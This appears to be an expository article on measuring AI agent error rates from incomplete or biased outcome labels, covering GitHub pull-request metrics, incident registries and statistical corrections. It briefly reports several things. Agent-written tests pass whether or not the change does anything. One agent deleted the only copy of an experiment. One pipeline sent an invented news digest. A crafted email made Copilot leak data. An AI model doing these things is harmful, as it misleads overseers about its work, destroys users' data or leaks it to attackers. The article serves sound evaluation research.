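Errors that people find by accident don't meet this condition. A customer who notices a wrong refund on a bank statement may report it, but hardly anyone reports a correct one. After a week, half of the errors in the 4% example have a label and none of the successes do, so the error rate among labelled actions is 100%.

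The condition can fail even when every action is reviewed. Suppose a reviewer confirms a correct refund within a day but needs two weeks to establish that one was wrong. After a week, every label is a success, so the labelled-only failure rate is zero. Waiting for all the reviews to finish would fix this.

### Errors that nobody ever discovers

Waiting doesn't help with errors that nobody ever discovers. The example assumed that people eventually discover every error. Suppose instead that 10% of the actions are wrong and people discover only 40% of those errors, with the same delays as before. They will eventually find errors in 4% of actions, and at every age the known error rate will be the same as if the true rate were 4% and every error were eventually discovered.

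No method that uses only discovery dates can distinguish these two agents. If Chapelle's model is applied to errors, p is the probability that an action is wrong and someone eventually discovers the error. 1 − p therefore includes both correct actions and errors that are never discovered. The Kaplan-Meier estimate also counts these undiscovered errors as actions without an error.

A known error rate that levels off is also weak evidence that few errors remain. Suppose 4% of actions are wrong, and people discover half of these errors after two days on average and the other half after 100 days. The known error rate is 2.1% after a week and 2.5% after a month. By then it has almost stopped rising, but more than a third of the errors are still undiscovered. Yin and colleagues estimate the rate by a fixed age because no one can determine the eventual rate from a limited period of observation.

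A company can therefore report the share of actions in which someone discovers an error within 30 days, but it needs a random audit to estimate the true error rate from that figure. In the example with a 10% error rate, auditors who checked 1,000 random actions from 30 days ago would find about 100 errors, of which the company would already know about 38. Dividing the known error rate of 3.8% by the 38% of errors already discovered gives the true rate of 10%, provided the auditors can recognise errors that everyone else missed.

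## Coding agents: merged, reverted and rewritten pull requests

Errors in software can also stay hidden for months, but coding agents leave an unusually detailed public record. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines it would add or delete. Automated checks then build the program and run its tests, and people may comment on the request or approve it. Someone with permission either merges the request, making the change part of the project, or closes it. If a merged change causes problems, developers may later revert it (undo it as a whole), fix the faulty lines or rewrite them.

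Each of these events can serve as an outcome label, but each covers only some changes and can be misleading:

| Label | Changes that can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass or fail | Changes in projects with automated tests | A bug passes if no test covers it |
| Approval | Requests that a reviewer reads | The reviewer judges the code before anyone uses it |
| Merge or closure | Requests that someone has decided on | People close good work as a duplicate, or ignore it |
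| Revert | Merged changes | Developers fix many bugs without a revert, and revert some sound changes |
| Later bug fix | Merged changes | Nobody fixes a bug that nobody has found |

Some agent code gets none of these labels, because a developer discards it before opening a pull request or adds it to the project without one. Other agent code is labeled but attributed to a human. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers 38,621 agent pull requests involving code that sets up servers and networks, and in 72% of them the agent's involvement wasn't disclosed. A researcher who mistakes such requests for human work mixes the agents' errors into the human baseline.

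### Tests that pass with or without the fix

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 merged pull requests that agents had written to make programs faster, and timed the code before and after each change. The change produced the claimed speedup in 18 cases and fell short of it in three. In the other nine, it made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

The tests that came with these changes would rarely have revealed this. In 17 of the 28 cases where Qi and colleagues could also run the tests on the old code, the old code passed too, so the agent would have earned the same success label without changing anything. One test written by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds.

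The 30 changes aren't a representative sample, because Qi and colleagues chose ones that were easy to build and run. The gains from such small, self-contained changes may also disappear most easily.

### What goes into a merge rate

Most large studies of coding agents use AIDev, a dataset that identifies agent pull requests from signs such as the account that opened them. Its subset from popular projects contains 33,596 pull requests by five agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open.

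Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, broke the same requests down by agent. Projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 65% from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from Copilot. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are now well over a year old. Codex opened 65% of the requests, which raises the overall merge rate. Without Codex, the rate would be 51%.

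The merge rates depend on the work people gave each agent as well as on the quality of its code. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly fixes bugs. But task mix explains almost none of the gap between Copilot and Codex. If Copilot had received Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate on each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. The task types are broad, though, and Codex's users may have given it easier work within each.

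A closed request is also weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected requests, balanced across the five agents. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, and 23% duplicated other work. Only 22% had a problem with the code itself, usually a failed build or test. If an agent's owner counted every closed request as an error, about four-fifths of those labels would be on requests with no identified fault in the code.

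Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes submitted by agents and found that a project's past merge rate for agent pull requests predicted acceptance better than anything they measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

Differences between projects can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. In the study of infrastructure code, projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed agent requests and 78.9% of the human ones, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Within the same repository, however, the agents' merge rate was 4 points lower than the humans'. The undisclosed agents seem to have worked more often in projects that merge most requests.

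### Who gets to press the merge button

The person who decides whether to merge a pull request may also be the person who asked the agent for it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests through their user's own account. Among the merged performance fixes, users merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests through a bot account, and someone else merged their work in every case that has a record of who merged it.

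Many of the users who merged their own agent's work did so within an hour, and nearly all of these quick merges have no written comment from a person. The owner of an audio project, for example, merged a 19-line Codex change after four minutes. The change was supposed to store a calculation's result so the program wouldn't repeat the work, but the code never filled in a value it needed to recognise stored results. The program kept repeating the calculation, yet the change still counts as a success in the merge rate.

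Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones in five repositories. All date from January to June 2025, and almost all the agent requests came from Devin.

| | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Approved requests were merged at almost the same rate whether an agent or a person had written them. The large gap was among unapproved requests, where human authors often merged their own work and made 88% of the merges. If projects had merged unapproved agent requests as often as unapproved human ones, the agents' overall merge rate would have been about 73% instead of 41%.

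The equal rates after approval show that the 39-point gap in merge rates can't be read as a 39-point gap in quality. The code may still have differed in quality, since the equal rates cover only requests that reviewers chose to approve. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the agents' rate was 39% and the humans' was 35%.

The coding agent Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, because they duplicated text in a model's prompt. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The same change is therefore labeled a failure for Devin and a success for the developer.

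### Reverts within 90 days

A revert comes after people have started using the code, so it should say more about quality than a merge does. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged requests from AIDev for 90 days each:

| Author | Share of requests merged | Share of merged requests reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
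| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain, and even those differences may come from the projects rather than the code. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but those repositories contain only 9,750 agent pull requests. The Codex row covers 17,756 merged pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects, which may revert changes more or less often.

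Developers can revert only merged changes, so the revert rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pull requests, 200 of them faulty, and developers later revert half of the faulty changes they merge. A project that merges everything will revert 100 of 1,000 changes, or 10%. A project whose reviewers reject 150 of the faulty requests will revert 25 of 850, or 2.9%, even though the agent did the same work.

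Reverts also undercount defects among merged changes. Kraishan looked for later commits that edited the pull request's most heavily changed file and had a message describing a revert. This method misses every bug that a developer fixed by rewriting a few lines, which is often easier than undoing the whole change. It may also include reverts of somebody else's change to the same file. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because projects sometimes undo working code during a redesign.

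### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Researchers who want to count bugs that never led to a revert can work backwards from the fixes. The standard method is the SZZ algorithm, named after its three inventors:

1. Find a later change that fixes a bug, using its message or a linked bug report.
2. List the old lines that the fix altered or deleted.
3. For each line, look up the last earlier change that touched it. Git, the system that stores the project's history, has a command for this called `git blame`.
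4. Label those earlier changes as faulty and all others as clean.

Suppose an agent adds a line in March that calculates a discount wrongly. In April a developer renames a variable on that line, and in May someone corrects the calculation. `git blame` points to the April change, so the developer gets the error label and the agent's change counts as clean. If the agent had omitted a check for negative prices, the fix might only add lines, leaving no old line to trace.

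*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects earlier measurements of errors in tracing code changes and classifying bug reports. Tracing by line finds the right change in 75% to 91% of cases. SZZ is an algorithm that looks for the change that introduced a bug, and its output differs for 6% to 13% of bug fixes when a different method is used to compare two versions of a file. In five projects, a third of the bug reports were misclassified.

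Recognising a bug fix from its message is unreliable too. Rahman and colleagues describe a change whose message begins with "fix:" but which only adjusted the style of 128 lines written by Devin so that an automated check would pass. A search for the word "fix" would count this change as a bug fix, and SZZ would then trace the supposed bug to Devin.

The clean label is even less certain than the faulty one, because it also covers changes whose bugs nobody has found or fixed yet. One merged change that Qi and colleagues tested added a faster search to a Java library, but the search could miss an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. The project later fixed this bug, but a researcher who had downloaded the project's history before the fix would have labelled the change clean.

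Qi and colleagues looked for other such cases by generating new tests for the changed lines. Of the 30 merged changes, 14 altered the program's behaviour in ways the request didn't mention. In ten of those, the program failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. Tracing would label such a change clean until someone reported and fixed the problem. This again counts a lack of reports as success, which favours projects with few users, who are less likely to run into a bug.

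A difference in bug fixes between agent and human code can reflect how closely developers check the code as well as its quality. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. This gap would appear if agents wrote more bugs, which is the simplest explanation, or if agents and people wrote equally many and developers were about one and a half times as likely to find those in agent code.

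Attention may be uneven, because agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent lines, although people made far more changes overall. If users often send an agent back over its own recent work, its bugs are more likely to be labeled. But an automated scanner, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bug, also found that agents introduced more security weaknesses per line. That supports the simpler explanation, at least for the kinds of weakness the scanner can detect.

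### How long the code survives

Another approach is to measure how long each line of code lasts before someone changes or deletes it. This avoids having to decide which changes are bug fixes, but the label is harder to interpret because developers rewrite correct code to add features, and a faulty line can survive for years if nobody looks at it.

Researchers disagree on whether human or agent code lasts longer. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human lines outlasted those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no clear overall difference. An earlier study by Rahman and Shihab, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that code from Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human code in the same repositories, while Devin's lasted about as long.

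Rahman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from how researchers measured survival. Through the end of 2025, they tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. Lines that nobody had changed by then were censored, meaning their full lifespans were unknown, so the team used Kaplan-Meier curves and related methods. Their main measure is the hazard ratio. If developers change 1 in 1,000 surviving human lines on a given day and 0.8 in 1,000 surviving agent lines, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer.

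They identified nine choices that every such study has to make:

- how to follow a line when the code around it moves
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or whole requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to tell why someone made it
- whether to compare code within the same repository or across all of them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
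- how to identify who modified it

The measured share of modified lines depends heavily on how lines are tracked and which files are included. If lines are tracked by their number in the file, inserting one at the top makes every line below it look different. When Rahman and colleagues checked by hand, only 36% of the modifications recorded this way were real, compared with 99% under a method that follows the line itself. Including generated files and files copied from elsewhere raised the share of human lines that appeared modified from 25% to 47%, though most of the extra lines came from a single file.

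The unit of counting also matters, because a single pull request can contain a large share of an agent's lines. One Devin request added 36,537 lines, 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers later modified only 5% of those lines. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every request did, and 1.56 when every block of lines did. Leaving out that one request raised the line-based ratio to 1.42. Each is a valid way of counting but measures something different, just as an error rate per tool call differs from one per completed task.

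### When labels from the same project aren't independent

Rahman and colleagues combined the main analysis choices into 88 specifications, each a complete way of running the analysis, to see how the choices act together. Half covered Devin and half the agents they call human-supervised (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). In each half, 22 specifications compared code across all repositories and 22 within the same repository.

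For Devin, the result depended above all on how they calculated the uncertainty. These are the verdicts from the 22 comparisons across repositories:

| How the analysis treats the lines | Devin's code modified sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines are independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines from one request belong together | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Lines from one repository belong together | 3 | 18 | 1 |

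The estimates are the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much evidence the analysis treats the lines as containing. If a developer reformats a 1,000-line file, every line gets a modification label on the same day for the same reason, so the labels are closer to one observation than to 1,000. Statisticians call data in related groups like this clustered.

In the main line-by-line analysis, treating lines as independent made the margin of error for Devin about 50 times too narrow. The resulting range for the hazard ratio, 0.88 to 0.91, looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer than human code. Grouping the lines by repository widened the range to 0.43 to 1.89, so developers might modify Devin's code less than half as often as human code or almost twice as often.

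The grouping is needed because results vary widely between projects. In one repository, developers modified 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In another, they modified 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines. Someone could collect hundreds of labels from one of these projects and still learn little about the next.

The same problem affects any agent's log. If labels come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same group, the variance of the measured error rate is larger than it would be for independent labels by this factor:

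1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled actions, 50 from each of 20 customers, and the correlation is 0.2 because each customer keeps asking for the same kind of work. The factor is 10.8, so the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 93 independent ones. If 10% of the actions were errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 16%, instead of the 8% to 12% that 1,000 independent labels would give. To narrow it much, the company would need to label actions from new customers, because more labels from the same 20 would add little information.

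Rahman and colleagues also checked how many verdicts chance alone could produce. They shuffled the pull requests' author labels 500 times and repeated all the analyses each time. In 35% of the shuffles, at least three specifications showed Devin's code being modified sooner. The three specifications that still showed this after grouping by repository are therefore no evidence of a real difference.

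None of the 22 specifications showed a clear difference between Devin's code and human code within the same repository. This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long, because only 31 repositories contained both. With that sample, the main analysis would reliably detect a difference only if developers modified Devin's code less than a third as often as human code, or more than three times as often.

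The result for supervised agents held up much better. With lines grouped by repository, their code lasted longer than human code in 13 of the 22 comparisons across repositories and 11 of the 22 within them. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many. Of the 44 estimates, 42 pointed the same way. Only one specification found that their code was modified sooner, and it tracked lines by number, the method that was usually wrong.

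Most of the supervised agents' advantage comes from Copilot. Its lines were about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same repository, and it was the only agent with a clear difference of its own. Claude Code, for example, contributed only 31 pull requests, and in *Will It Survive?* one of them accounted for a third of its lines. Copilot's advantage may also reflect the tasks it was assigned. Adjusting for file age and type didn't remove the supervised agents' advantage, but no adjustment can show whether developers left the code alone because it worked or because they had no reason to look at it.

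### Re-running the earlier studies

Rahman and colleagues then applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own lines. Some of the original results reappeared, but changing one choice was often enough to alter them:

| Study | Original result | Same design on the new data | After changing one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Human code outlasts every agent's | Holds for Claude Code and Devin, but not for Codex or Copilot | Within repositories only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
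| Kraishan | Copilot's code needs fewer follow-up changes than human code | Holds | Allowing for differences between repositories, no agent differs |
| Xia and Miller | Agent code gets bug fixes and other corrections at a 49% higher rate | 32% lower when keywords identify the corrections | 37% higher when language models identify them |

Neither figure for corrections in the new data is clearly different from zero, so these results don't refute Xia and Miller, whose data are also more recent. But they show that the direction of the estimate can depend on how researchers recognise a correction. The language models are the better choice here because they agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.7), while the keyword rules reached only 0.38.

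Rahman and colleagues also used 618 hand-labelled changes to correct for the models' mistakes. After this correction, about 24% of the changes to each group's code repaired a defect, whether Devin, a supervised agent or a person had originally written the code. This percentage covers only modifications people made, so it still leaves out defects that nobody had repaired by the end of 2025.

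## Incident records: counting only the failures that surfaced

GitHub keeps every merged change, including those whose bugs nobody has found, so researchers at least know how many changes there were. Most agents leave no public record until something goes wrong and someone writes it up. A collection of such reports therefore omits failures that nobody noticed, rather than including them without a label.

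### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. It performs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and papers, and sends the results to Wu over WhatsApp and Discord. The paper covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which something had failed while the automated checks reported no problem. Wu included an incident only if someone later traced its cause and wrote a full report.

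The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed. In one, the agent saved notes in a file whose name triggered an instruction in the software running it. The instruction was for the model to answer with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention. Another component deleted that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. In another failure, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system had denied access. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the diagnostic software recorded their empty output as normal.

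A person reading the agent's messages noticed about 70% of the failures, for instance because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of them.

In one incident, a nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches and asked it to find interesting signals. A malformed character in text copied from the web cut a request short, and the server returned an error page. The job's logging code wrote the error message to the same channel as the model's answers, so the job stored it as an answer. A model then looked for connections between the stored answers, found error messages, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this invented news to the user as a routine digest. An owner who counted completed jobs, or who took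 no reported problems to mean success, would have recorded this run as a success.

Wu's figures come from one system with one unusually attentive user. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators. Claude also co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper.

The 70% of incidents that people found also depends on how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that a test caught at once had no silent phase, so it isn't among the 22. If tests had immediately caught another 78 failures, people would have found only about 15 of the 100 total. The same selection affects Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, which found that existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked repeats of 13.

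Benchmarks are better evidence that silent failure is common, because researchers know how every run ended. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Some runs that passed had done lasting damage. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

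### Failures that were still silent in June

Wu acknowledges that the data omit failures that were still undetected when the study ended, and calls the recorded delays "right-censored". The standard term is "right-truncated", and the difference determines which corrections are possible.

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains the distinction between censoring and right truncation. A censored case, such as an advertising click that hasn't yet led to a purchase, is already in the log. With right truncation, researchers learn of a case only once it has ended, so they don't know how many others are still open, or whether any are.

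Truncation makes delays look shorter than they are. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that group only if they died within five days, so the group's average time from symptoms to death was shorter than the true average. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the disease's average incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correcting for truncation.

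The effect can be much larger for an agent. Suppose one silent failure begins every day for eight weeks, and people take 30 days on average to notice each one, with delays that follow an exponential distribution. At the end of the eight weeks:

| | Failures | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed, so in the records | 31 | 14 days |
| Still silent, so absent | 25 | Not yet known |
| All | 56 | 30 days |

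Someone who had only the records would conclude that people notice failures after two weeks. The Kaplan-Meier method would handle the 25 open cases as censored if the owner had a list of all 56 failures and their starting dates, but the owner can't list failures that nobody has noticed.

A company can also create truncation by accident. If it calculates its average time to resolve an incident from closed incidents only, it leaves out the open ones, which tend to take longer. That mistake is easy to undo because the open incidents are still on file.

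True truncation allows only a partial correction, which compares each delay with the longest one that could have entered the data. In the example, every failure from the first four weeks had at least 28 days to surface. Among those that surfaced within 28 days, about 61% did so within 14 days, and this share is correct. But we can't tell from the records what share of failures takes longer than the whole observation period to surface. Seaman and colleagues point out that this share could in principle be anything, and that a curve can fit the observed delays well without providing evidence about the unobserved ones.

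Wu's agent had been running for only about three months by 2 June, so no recorded failure could have gone unnoticed for longer than that. The 60-day maximum is therefore almost no help in estimating how many failures might stay hidden for a year.

### A catalogue of 487 public incidents

Public catalogues cover many more systems, but their contents depend on what people choose to publish. For *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and quote. One person decided the labels, and a second checked them all while able to see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure independent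 agreement. The team declares a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry separates real harm from harm that someone has only shown to be possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer. How often a record involves real harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

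| Type of disclosure | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% therefore mostly reflects the mix of record types. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with harm just as rare among them, the share would be about 24%, even though agents would have caused hardly any more harm.

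A single source can also shift the figures. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of these involved real harm. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those 75 records would raise the share with real harm to 31%.

### Does autonomy lead to harm?

Kumar and colleagues also labelled how independently each agent had acted. Among the 336 records, the share with real harm rises steeply with autonomy. The third column below counts attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, as opposed to researchers' findings:

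| Autonomy | Records | Attacks and failures in use | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval to act | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns rise together. Most records about assistants are researchers' findings, which almost never involve harm, while most records about fully autonomous agents are attacks and failures in use, which usually involve harm.

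This pattern can appear even if autonomy makes no difference. Suppose two kinds of agent each cause ten harmful incidents, and the press reports all of them. Researchers also publish 90 harmless demonstrations against the first kind, because it is easy to obtain, and ten against the second. Harm then appears in 10% of the records for the first kind and 50% of those for the second.

Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. Across the full catalogue, the shares became 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The steep rise disappears, though the 41% figure depends on disclosure types with only one or two records.

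The recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents do cause more harm, a larger share of their records will be harmful incidents rather than demonstrations, and giving every group the same mix removes that real difference along with the bias. The catalogue can't show whether the difference between groups comes from actual harm or from the bias.

### Why a catalogue can't give a failure rate

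A failure rate divides failures by all the actions agents took. The registry doesn't count successful actions, so its 24% is a share of published records, not the chance that an agent causes harm. A rising number of records also doesn't show that agents are getting worse. If the records doubled in a year while agents took ten times as many actions, the number of records per action would have fallen by four-fifths.

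Even if we knew how many actions agents took, dividing the number of incident records by that total would give the true rate of harm multiplied by the chance that a harmful event becomes public. This is the silence-as-success rate again. The chance of an event becoming public varies between companies and countries. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

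The counts also depend on each catalogue's rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD's monitor, two of the best-known collections. Some entries combine several related events. Because so much harm goes unreported, the paper describes such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Aviation has the same difficulty. NASA warns that the voluntary aviation reports it collects can't show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common.

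Researchers who start from runs instead of incident reports can calculate a failure rate because they know how many runs they examined. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about one for every six runs. The tasks were all security-focused, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

A registry of failures is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands that nobody had asked for, and InjecAgent has no cases of this kind.

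Developers can also estimate the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure they haven't seen yet. The Good-Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 random runs, the chance is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit for this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The limit requires sampled runs and reliable failure labels, so developers can't apply it to a catalogue of published incidents.

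### Capture-recapture: estimating what two reviewers missed

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures reviewers have missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in software inspection to 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

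Suppose two people separately review the same agent log. The first finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The first reviewer found 40% of the second's failures, so by the same reasoning as for the two tuberculosis tests, the first reviewer's 40 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
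| First reviewer found it | 12 | 28 |
| First reviewer missed it | 18 | 42 (estimated) |

The two reviewers found 58 different failures, which leaves an estimated 42 unfound. This estimate is rough because so few failures were found by both reviewers. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of about 97 failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65 to 129.

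As with the tuberculosis tests, the estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same failures, usually the subtle ones. The following log would produce exactly the same counts:

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| First reviewer found | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Second reviewer found | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Both found | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 60 | 80 | 100 |

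Within each column the reviewers work independently, and the formula gives the right total. Combining the columns gives an estimate of 100 failures when there are actually 140, because most of the failures both reviewers found are obvious ones. The estimate therefore implies that 42 failures remain unfound, when the number is 82. Estimating obvious and subtle failures separately would fix this, but only if someone can sort them reliably, and the estimate for subtle failures here depends on a single failure that both reviewers found.

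Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that when reviewers tend to find the same items, the usual estimate of the number missed is a lower bound. In this example, at least 42 failures have not been found, ignoring chance error. In one of their own examples, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those 200. The reviewers' recommendations overlap so little that they must have missed at least 150 other acceptable papers, and so found at most 44% of the acceptable papers.

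Other problems make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on refunds and the other on address changes, they will share few finds even if each is thorough. Shared finds can also be missed when the reviewers describe the same failure in different words. If that hid four of the 12 shared finds, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. False alarms inflate it too, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues used text searches to estimate how often parts of a large computer-checked proof were used in other files. About 18% of one search's matches were false, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

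Two records that miss entries for the same reason distort an estimate more than two careless reviewers do. In the main experiment of *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, two logs of an agent's actions passed through relays that crashed together, so both lost many of the same entries. Comparing only these two logs produced a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the changes that the actions left in the system, raised this to 269. An owner can't tell from the estimates alone when they are wrong. An owner looking for wrong refunds would therefore learn more by comparing a reviewer's list with the payment system's records than by asking a second person to read the same log.

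The overlap between reviewers' findings can't reveal a failure that every reviewer is bound to miss. Two people who read only the digest about the Hugging Face crisis, for example, might both have believed it. Chang and Zhang conclude that the only way to estimate the number of missed items without making assumptions about the reviewers is to judge a random sample of the items that nobody picked out. In their example, 800 of the 1,000 papers were recommended by no AI reviewer. Judging 192 of those 800 would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share of all 1,000 papers the reviewers missed. For the digest, the person judging the sample would also have to check the news against another source.

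## One agent log, corrected by six methods

The owner of a real agent log doesn't know the true error rate, so a real log can't show which correction gets it right. A constructed log can. The one below contains the same 10,000 actions and 400 errors as the first worked example, now split into simple and complex tasks:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
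| Errors | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| True error rate | 1% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Labelled errors | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Labelled successes | 297 | 183 | 480 |
| Unlabelled actions | 5,685 | 3,715 | 9,400 |

All these numbers are invented. People label 30% of the errors and 5% of the successes in both groups, and every label is correct. The owner can see everything in the table except the errors and the true error rates. Without a correction, the owner would estimate an error rate of 20% from the labelled actions alone, or 1.2% by counting unlabelled actions as successes.

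### Bounds without assumptions

An owner who refuses to guess anything about the unlabelled actions can still write:

error rate = share labelled × error rate among labelled + share unlabelled × error rate among unlabelled

In this log, the overall error rate is 6% × 20% plus 94% × the unknown error rate among unlabelled actions. If none of the unlabelled actions is an error, the overall rate is 1.2%, and if all of them are, it is 95.2%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to Manski, who proposed it in 1989. The width of the range always equals the share of missing labels, here 94 percentage points, so a longer log with the same share of labels gives an equally wide range.

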